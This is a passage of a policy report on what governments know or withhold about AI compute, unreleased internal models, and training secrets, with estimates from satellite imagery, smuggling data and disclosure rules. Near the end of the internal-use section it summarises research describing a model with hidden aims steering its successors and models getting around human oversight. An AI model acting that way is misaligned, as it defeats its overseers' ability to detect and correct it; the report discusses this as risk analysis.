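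Differences between two countries' trade records can be more informative. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Analysts can use **satellite images** to estimate computing power building by building and add up the results. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, AI data centers give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually sits outside or on the roof. Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that estimate how much power the computers inside use. They then infer which chips the building holds from what the owner was buying at the time. Where they can, they check the result against building permits, backup generators and company statements.

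Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images to assess a data center in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that one building had started operating in June 2025 because some of its cooling fans looked blurred, which meant they were turning. Cars parked outside another building were part of the evidence that it was operating too. By August 2026, the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, mostly inferred from Huawei's own chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

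Epoch expects its estimate of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. It has also made larger mistakes. It first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook the building's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, but they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

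On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments post permits online, and the list can't yet be used to estimate China's total AI computing power.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

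Epoch based this figure on separate estimates of supply and demand. For supply, it added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of these, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators probably miss most smuggling. Epoch assumed that they detect about 25% of it, and possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. For demand, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. The median estimates were 530,000 for supply and 700,000 for demand, and Epoch averaged random draws from the two to get the combined figure.

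The agreement between the two is encouraging, but neither can establish the detection rate. Official Chinese documents contain only traces of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. The newsletter ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

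ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put smuggled chips together with the other sources:

| Source of China's computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
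| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and reached almost the same total.

Rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. ChinaTalk based its estimate on known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, and allowed for undiscovered ones. It doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel to and from China. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter much for training, which seems right because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. The estimate may already be out of date, since the Commerce Department placed further restrictions in November 2026 on chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers can rent, as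 AsiaOne reported.

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million. The same reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which would equal about 1.6 million H100s if measured in FP16. The official figure is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total and above the 1.4 million that ChinaTalk attributes to legal purchases and Chinese-made chips combined. It may therefore include smuggled chips, but the ranges are too wide to be sure, and officials may be counting old or weak chips that ChinaTalk leaves out.

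### How many chips fit in a gigawatt

Power is often the easiest thing to learn about a data center, so analysts need a way to turn it into chips. Take a site that draws 1 gigawatt, or 1,000,000 kilowatts. Cooling and other equipment use some of this. If the site draws 1.2 watts for each watt of computing, about 833,000 kilowatts reach the computers. An H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and network is included. The site then holds

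1,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.4) ≈ 595,000 chips

Both inputs are uncertain. A site might draw 1.1 to 1.4 watts per watt of computing, and a chip might need 1.2 to 1.7 kilowatts. The least efficient combination gives about 420,000 chips and the most efficient about 760,000. By default, Epoch assumes that sites draw 1.2 watts per watt of computing for the large cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so an analyst who knows the owner can narrow the range.

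The calculation needs updating because few companies still fill new sites with H100s. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers uses about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to cover everything else in the computer room, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. The same gigawatt site would hold about 400,000 of these chips, but each does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the site is equivalent to about a million H100s.

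Other chips give very different results. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska that gets the equivalent of 199,000 H100s from 237 megawatts of computing equipment, using Google's own chips. Applying its ratio, and the one for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, to the same gigawatt gives:

| Chips in the site | Computing power supply per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in a 1-gigawatt site |
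|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend (as at Horinger) | 2.1 kW | 400,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 595,000 |
| Google chips (as at Omaha) | 1.2 kW | 700,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 0.84 kW | 1,000,000 |

An analyst who measures a site's power perfectly but guesses the wrong chips could misestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the full spread from the other two uncertainties. This is a particular problem in China, where an analyst might assume a site is full of Huawei chips when it contains smuggled Nvidia ones.

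The estimate also assumes that every rack is full. Epoch reports an occupancy rate of about 76% for the Horinger area, which would reduce the estimate from 595,000 chips to about 452,000. Even a correct count would not show what the chips are used for. They could be training a new model, answering customers' questions, running a weather forecast for an air force, or sitting idle until someone rents them. Epoch notes that AI companies' rental deals with cloud companies are often secret, so outsiders sometimes can't tell who is using a building they have measured by satellite.

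### Locations, customers and military shares

States omit different parts of a declaration for different reasons. Security is a plausible reason to withhold a complete list of sites, but a much less plausible reason to withhold information about a single commercial site. The American and Chinese governments don't seem very worried about disclosures of single sites. American permits give the address of a data center and often the number and size of its backup generators, and a local government in Inner Mongolia announced the completion of one of Huawei's buildings.

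The share of chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies use is more sensitive, because a rival would learn from it how much capacity a state has set aside for war and which sites matter most. C4ADS found that most of the institutions buying restricted chips in its sample had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. This gives Beijing another reason to leave users out of its statistics.

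Companies withhold information about their customers and suppliers mostly for commercial reasons. If a cloud company revealed who rents its chips, competitors would know whom to approach, and a chip designer's order book shows how well its products are selling. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would answer.

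A regulator could still collect the answers in confidence. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk was still calling for the rule more than two years later. The Commerce Department could adopt such a rule without a new law, so the US government is responsible for not having collected this information, which it therefore can't share.

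### Would either country hide its total?

Export controls give China a motive to hide smuggled chips. Selling these chips is not a crime inside China, as Epoch points out, but declaring them could endanger the supply. If Beijing declared 600,000 restricted Nvidia chips, American investigators who had traced 300,000 would know they were missing half the chips, and a breakdown by model and year would show them when the trade grew.

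A single total in EFLOPS doesn't show which chips a country has, because it adds smuggled H100s and weaker chips together. A wish to hide the chip types would therefore explain why China publishes a total but withholds the types. But the ministry may simply find a total easier to present, and officials were publishing totals in this form before the export controls began, so the pattern doesn't prove that motive.

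China may also want to overstate how many AI chips it can produce domestically. If Washington believed that Huawei could soon supply the whole country, it might decide that export controls were pointless and drop them. The ministry also has a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, and officials with targets to meet usually prefer generous counting methods. Outside estimates would make very large claims hard to believe. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's.

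Chinese developers have publicized their use of domestic chips less than this motive would predict. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. Among notable developers, it found only Zhipu AI documenting that it trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The press has widely reported that DeepSeek uses them too, but DeepSeek hasn't said so in its technical reports. A country campaigning to show that it no longer needs Nvidia would presumably want its best-known AI company to mention using Huawei's chips.

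Hiding smuggled chips would lower China's reported total, and exaggerating domestic production would raise it. If China did both, the errors could partly cancel, and the total might look right even though the breakdown was badly wrong. The official figure's closeness to outside estimates is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it first appears.

The American shortage of AI chips is public, though the United States might want to hide it because it could show a rival where American companies are vulnerable. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that American AI companies "can't get enough" AI chips, and IFP, another, notes that the large cloud companies themselves cite a lack of computing power as a constraint. People who oppose selling chips to China have good reason to publicize the shortage, because it supports their argument that each exported chip is one fewer for an American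 customer. The lack of a total for American computing power is therefore hard to explain by security, commercial or bargaining motives. More likely, no agency has had the job of producing one.

### Large totals and small sites

National totals are arguably too visible to be worth hiding. Gigawatt data centers take years to build and need substations and rows of cooling equipment that commercial satellites can photograph. A handful of listed companies make or buy most of the chips. ChinaTalk estimated China's total to within a factor of about two without help from the Chinese or US government, which would be accurate enough to show that the United States is far ahead.

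Small or hidden sites arguably matter most, at least if countries ever agree to limit AI development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts training. Under an agreement, a country that wanted to cheat would have a reason to split a run among many small sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips in each. Because they consider covert data centers hard to detect, they would rather track the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the task of ruling out hidden sites from that of checking known ones, and ranks satellite images among the less robust supplements to other methods.

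A site with 5,000 H100-class chips would draw only about 8.4 megawatts, using the same multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 as before. Epoch says that its list misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Twenty of these small sites would have 100,000 chips in total. If slow connections between sites caused no delays, the chips could do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, some thirty times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Distributed training loses some speed, but the total would have to fall by more than 95% to drop below the EU's threshold.

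ChinaTalk's range for China's total is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, thirty times the size of a hidden stock of 100,000 chips. An exact official total would narrow the range, but it wouldn't reveal the twenty sites unless the government chose to count them. Outsiders already know the totals well enough to judge which country is ahead, so governments would give up little by confirming them. A country worried about secret training would need a list of sites and a way to confirm that it was complete, but this is the information that a government fearing attack has the best reason to withhold.

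## Models that are not released or are used only inside companies

Even a complete list of a country's data centers wouldn't show which models run in them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates and reports that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. A rival state that judges American AI by the products on sale will therefore underestimate it and won't know by how much.

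### What the gap hides

Suppose the best American product is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If American companies have in-house models four months ahead of their products, and Chinese companies have in-house models one month ahead of theirs, the real lead is ten months. In general,

real lead = lead in released models + leader's hidden gap − rival's hidden gap

Outsiders can estimate the capabilities of released models by testing them. A government might find out how much more capable its own companies' unreleased models are, but it has to guess the difference for another country's companies.

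The gap also makes it harder to see how fast the lead is changing. If an in-house model makes American researchers 1.5 times as fast as Chinese ones, the American lead grows by about six months of Chinese progress in a year. A rival that watches only products doesn't see the effect until after the next release.

A lead of the same number of months also hides a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up, as the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues. If a measure of ability, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, doubles every four months, a model four months ahead is twice as able by that measure. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead makes it four times as able.

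Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the number of months between internal and released models to grow too. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, work with cloud partners and lawyers, and train the model for jobs that its own researchers don't need done, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. A company may also fear that each release will turn the public or the government against it. These are reasons to expect a wider gap, but they don't measure it. But competition and large bills for chips also push companies that sell AI to release their models.

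### Evidence from 2026

Some of the best evidence of the gap comes from mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to The Decoder. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

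A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, also came in November. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence found it on the third day of running a research system built on a non-public Anthropic model. As this case shows, companies other than the developer can have access to a model that isn't public. An analyst who hears of an unreleased model should ask how many partners are using it, since a foreign government might learn about the model or steal access to it through any of them.

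These results show the least that the unreleased models can do, but not how old the models are or how widely companies use them. A model that excels at mathematics may also be worse at running a factory or planning an attack.

Outsiders can learn of a model even if it is never released to them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but it confirmed in late September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A foreign analyst could learn from the September announcement that OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished model and had held it back over safety. But OpenAI could have kept using the model internally, so the announcement reveals little about its research in the following weeks.

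OpenAI has published more about its research than most governments could have found out themselves. In October, its AI agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). Success varied widely by type of task, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

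A rival can't calculate research speed from the 46% alone. If tasks of this kind made up all of a researcher's work, and handing them to an agent took no time, the researcher would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. If they made up 30% of the work, the figure would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.46), or about 1.2. Experiments also have to wait for chips, however quickly someone writes the code. Better evidence on research speed exists, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative when it examined the company in the fall.

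By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). The November report put the figure at $2,400. A rise this large in about three months suggests that researchers think the AI's work is useful, though heavy use doesn't prove that it is.

### What Washington hears before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It created the US government's main route to early access to a model, a voluntary review of up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Developers can ask earlier, while a model is still in development, whether it will count as a "covered frontier model", the kind the review is for. Under the order, this arrangement does not authorize a mandatory license.

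The order omits much of what a rival would most like to know. Coverage depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that is outstanding at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so the order sets no deadline for a model that its developer decides is too dangerous to give to anyone else. Mills reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now favor keeping the strongest models in-house, and this arrangement would work worst for those models.

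A draft from May allowed a 90-day window, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final window of 30 days gives officials little time to study a model that its developer may have been using for months.

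On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing security program, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

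The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig sees an escalation in the use of export controls, and its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

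The episode matters for internal models because the directive applied inside the company, covering a British engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco as well as a customer in Shanghai. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the government didn't give even Anthropic the specific details of its concern. Officials can therefore learn about a model from its developer and reach a conclusion without telling the developer, let alone another government.

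The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments of September 29, adds outside auditors. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them and to form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are due. An auditor could check claims about models that no customer has seen. The White House has yet to announce the terms that will determine whether anyone outside the company and the US government will read the results.

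### California, Brussels and Beijing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the clearest legal duty to report on internal use. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

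These summaries of internal use cover the dangers a model poses. A developer might have to explain how a model could get around human oversight, but the law doesn't require developers to report how good the model is at mathematics or how much it speeds up research. The public can't obtain the summaries under California's public records law because SB 53 exempts them, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows officials to pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government, but it doesn't expressly allow them to pass on the summaries.

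Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report covers how the developer has used the model, including in building or testing other models, and describes the versions it uses in-house. This information is closer to what a foreign government would want to know than anything in the American order. But the AI Office normally gets the report only when the model is about to go on sale, and it gets none on a model that the developer never plans to sell. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has refused.

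China also ties its main filing requirement to public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about politically forbidden content or discrimination. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing but not their test results.

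The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can use a model in-house without filing it. Chinese officials may still know about such models, because a 2017 law obliges organizations to support state intelligence work and officials have many informal ways to ask. Outsiders can't tell how often officials ask.

The table shows what each government receives about a large American model, assuming that the developer takes part in the voluntary arrangements.

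| Stage | US government | California | EU AI Office | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | What the developer volunteers | Nothing specific to the model | Notice that the model is coming, if it is bound for Europe | Nothing |
| Internal use | What the developer volunteers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Usually nothing more | Nothing |
| Last 30 days before partners get it | Access, if the model is covered | The same summaries | Perhaps a draft of the model report | Nothing |
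| Public release | Access like any customer | The developer's published report | Model report, and documentation on request | What everyone can read or test |
| Kept in-house for good | What the developer volunteers | The same summaries | Nothing, unless the developer had planned a sale | News reports and published results |

Information about a model in internal use mostly goes to the developer's own government and no further. However, the European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to the first Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some American models before release. In both cases the information came from the company under its own agreement, not from the US government.

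The US government could also stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders can't tell whether the testing framework, which the government hasn't published, does this. The June 12 directive shows that officials have another way to do it. According to Anthropic, the directive's ban on foreign nationals made no exception for allies.

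Whether the US government is withholding information about internal models depends partly on what it could make developers disclose. Under President Biden, it used the Defense Production Act to make them report on very large training runs, until President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January 2025. Another administration might be able to require such reports again, though Congress has to keep renewing the act. The government probably has some of this information and could get more, but nobody has asked for it through an international transparency arrangement.

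### What a report on internal use would contain

Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on internal deployment, in 2025. The primer describes two dangers. In one, a company puts a model with hidden aims to work on AI research, and the model influences its successors before anyone notices. In the other, the model works as intended, and the company uses it to gain enormous power out of public view. Reporting rules mostly cover accidents and misuse and rarely address the second danger, though it would worry a rival state most.

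Apollo recommended that companies test and control models before using them internally, write down who may use them and for what, and set up an oversight board. It also proposed sharing the most important facts with selected outsiders, including governments, and planning with governments for emergencies. Restricting the readership is useful because a report detailed enough to be worth reading would be unsafe to publish.

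Kwon and Casper's later study of American and European rules shows where such a report could go wrong. Rules may be unclear about whether they cover internal systems, and regulators may assess a system only once even though the developer keeps changing it. An accurate report on a model in March could describe a version that nobody uses by May, because engineers have since trained it further or connected it to new tools.

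Taken together, these criticisms suggest that a useful report would give:

- each model in substantial internal use, with the date that use began
- what the model can do that public models can't
- how many people and agents use it, and for which kinds of work
- what it can reach, such as the company's code, its training runs or the open internet
- who can stop it, and how the company would notice that it needed stopping
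- incidents since the last report, and any large change to the model or its access

A regulator would need all of this information. A foreign government trying to gauge the size of the lead would care most about the first three items. The fourth and fifth would be the most useful to a saboteur because they in effect describe the security measures. The last would matter to any country with computers that a runaway model might reach.

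### Models made for governments

Some models are not released to the public because the customer is a state. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. It said these models refused less often when working with classified material. OpenAI offered custom models for national security the same month, and had already agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

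If a public model and its government version come from the same pre-training, they probably have similar general abilities, so the public model is a fairly good guide to what the government version can do. It is a poor guide to what the government version will do, because developers can train that version to accept requests the public one refuses, and the agency can add its own data. A foreign analyst who finds that the public version won't help plan a cyberattack can't tell from this whether the government version would.

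Reporting rules largely don't cover these models. The EU AI Act's defense exclusion can exempt them, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a model's weights are public, its developer may not know about a government version. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at military institutes, had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into a tool for intelligence work. Anyone could download the original, so Meta could not report the adaptation.

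Security is a plausible reason to hide which agency uses a government model and what data the model was trained on. It is a weaker reason to hide that such models exist, since companies announce them to attract customers.

### Why companies and states keep quiet

Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep quiet about a model before release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months. A competitor that knew the release date could hurry out its own product or cut its prices. The same motive could explain why the industry wants 14 days of government access instead of 90, since each extra week of review could delay sales.

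Companies with listed shares must tell investors about important risks, and foreign governments can read the same documents. Anthropic, which recently listed on Nasdaq, revealed in an amended filing in November that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Companies also have a reason to advertise to investors what their hidden models can do. The public learned of the Riemann proof from an announcement, but of the employees' fears from unnamed sources. That looks like selective release of flattering facts, although OpenAI also published its agents' 75% failure rate, and both companies have admitted to embarrassing problems.

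Security is the best reason for withholding some details. Someone planning to steal a model would want to know which cluster holds it and which employees can access the weights, and someone planning to misuse it would want to know which safeguards are missing. But spies presumably assume that American companies have better models than they sell, and after the proofs of 2026 they would learn little from a statement that one exists.

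A state might also want to keep a rival uncertain about its capabilities. If the US government planned to surprise China with what American models can do, it would prefer that companies not publish famous proofs produced by their models. It has let companies publish them, which is some evidence against a general policy of surprise, though it could still be hiding cyber abilities, which the NSA assesses in secret. The proofs would be useful if the aim were deterrence, because they show what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it, and they are credible in the way Fearon's theory requires, since a weaker model couldn't have produced them.

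The commercial reason would probably be enough to keep a model's existence and dates secret even without the others. It weakens once customers can use the model, because most of the advantage is then gone. This suggests offering to receive the information in confidence or a few months late. If a government refused even that for a model already on sale, the refusal would more likely have another reason.

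The reason for the June 12 directive is harder to judge. It singled out foreigners, which is more consistent with a fear that another state would obtain the models than with a fear of criminals, many of whom are American. But Anthropic had fallen out with the administration that year over military use of its models, so observers could also suspect that the directive was meant to put pressure on the company. The government has not said what its specific concern was, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

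### Does a lead of a few months matter?

One view is that disclosing internal models to other states isn't worth the trouble. The strongest Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and most models a company builds reach the public in some form. By the time officials have written a report, cleared it with lawyers and sent it abroad, the foreign government could be testing the released model. On this view, negotiators should focus on subjects that will still be secret in a year.

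The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose developers report every three months, and it takes another month to check a report and pass it to a foreign government. If a model spends five months in-house, the government always learns about it before its release. If it spends two months in-house, the government learns in time only when a report falls due during the first month, which would happen about one time in three. Routine descriptions of models about to go on sale are therefore worth little to a foreign government unless they are passed on faster than that.

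The opposite view is that the most important things happen during these few months. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst security incidents, including the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face. The victims of such an incident can't prepare for a model they have never heard of. A model also helps build its successor during this time, so a lead of only a few months may be growing. A rival that hears only that hidden models are "far more powerful" may overestimate them and respond by, for example, rushing its own models into use with fewer checks.

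The second view is more convincing for incidents and for models that a developer plans to keep in-house. An incident report can be useful within hours, even if the model is about to go on sale. If a model stays in-house permanently, others won't learn about it through a release. The first view is more convincing for an ordinary model in its last weeks before launch, when a government could reasonably decline to report anything except accidents.

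Patel would remove much of the gap instead of reporting on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days by then. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public shouldn't trust the model to help build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

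If every company followed Patel's rule, Chinese officials could study an American model for three months before it contributed to the next one, and Americans could do the same with Chinese models. Rivals could also use those months to train their own models on the released model's answers. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do advanced AI research, which would keep a rival from using them directly to build better ones, but their answers to ordinary questions would still be useful for training.

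## Training methods, data and model weights

Officials tend to group four separate secrets as intellectual property: model weights, algorithmic secrets, training data and the records of a training run. The records cover how many chips the run used, what it cost, how fast the model improved and what went wrong. A rival that trains on a model's answers gets part of its ability, but not the model itself or the method used to make it.

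### How each secret gets out

Weights are easy to carry away because they are only a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes almost twelve days, which gives security staff time to notice. The best-known leaks didn't require espionage. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to selected researchers, and in early 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked a model from the French company Mistral.

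Staff who move to a competitor take their knowledge of training methods with them, and California, home to most of the leading American developers, doesn't enforce contracts that prevent such moves. Competitors can also work out a method for themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering, but didn't explain how the model had been trained. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model.

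Authors and publishers hold the rights to many of the texts used as training data, and some have sued developers. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to hide its data even when security, competitors and bargaining aren't concerns.

Records of a training run can help a competitor avoid expensive mistakes. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours, and broke them down by cause. Anyone planning a cluster of that size could use the breakdown to decide which spare parts to buy.

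The lifetimes in the table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Secret | Who owns it | How long it stays valuable | Usual ways out | Does a government hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Until an equally good model is free to download, often a year or less | Theft, careless partners | Rarely, mostly where an agency runs the model on its own machines |
| Algorithmic secrets | The developer | Months to a few years | Publication, staff moves, rediscovery | The EU's AI Office can request a description |
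| Training data | The developer, alongside the holders of rights in the texts | Years, if others can't collect the same data | Lawsuits, staff moves, a model's own answers | The AI Office can request a description; courts see some of it in confidence |
| Records of a run | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Until competitors have done a run of that size | Technical papers, investor filings, satellite images | The AI Office can request the scale and duration |

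The US government can ask developers for their training methods, data and model weights, but no standing federal rule requires developers to hand them over. Most governments therefore lack this information more often than they withhold it.

### What a better method is worth

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead of a rival's can get the same result with 12,500 chips as the rival gets with 100,000.

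The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the methods are worth to a state. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. To make up for this with better methods alone, Chinese developers would have to be about 23 months ahead (14 to 40 months across Epoch's interval). If they stole American methods, they would match the United States on methods but still be short of chips.

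Some rivals would gain more than others from stolen methods. Gundlach and colleagues found in a 2025 study that most of the gain from these improvements depended on scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly. A stolen method is therefore most useful to a country that already has large clusters, so controls on chips also limit how much a thief can gain from one.

These estimates end in 2023, and progress inside the companies has since sped up. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published perplexity measurements for the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a better predictor of a very large body of data. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the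 pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

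That measurement reflects more than better methods, because a model also predicts text better when its developer uses more chips or more data. OpenAI also measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more code could lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else. Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

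### Open weights, closed records

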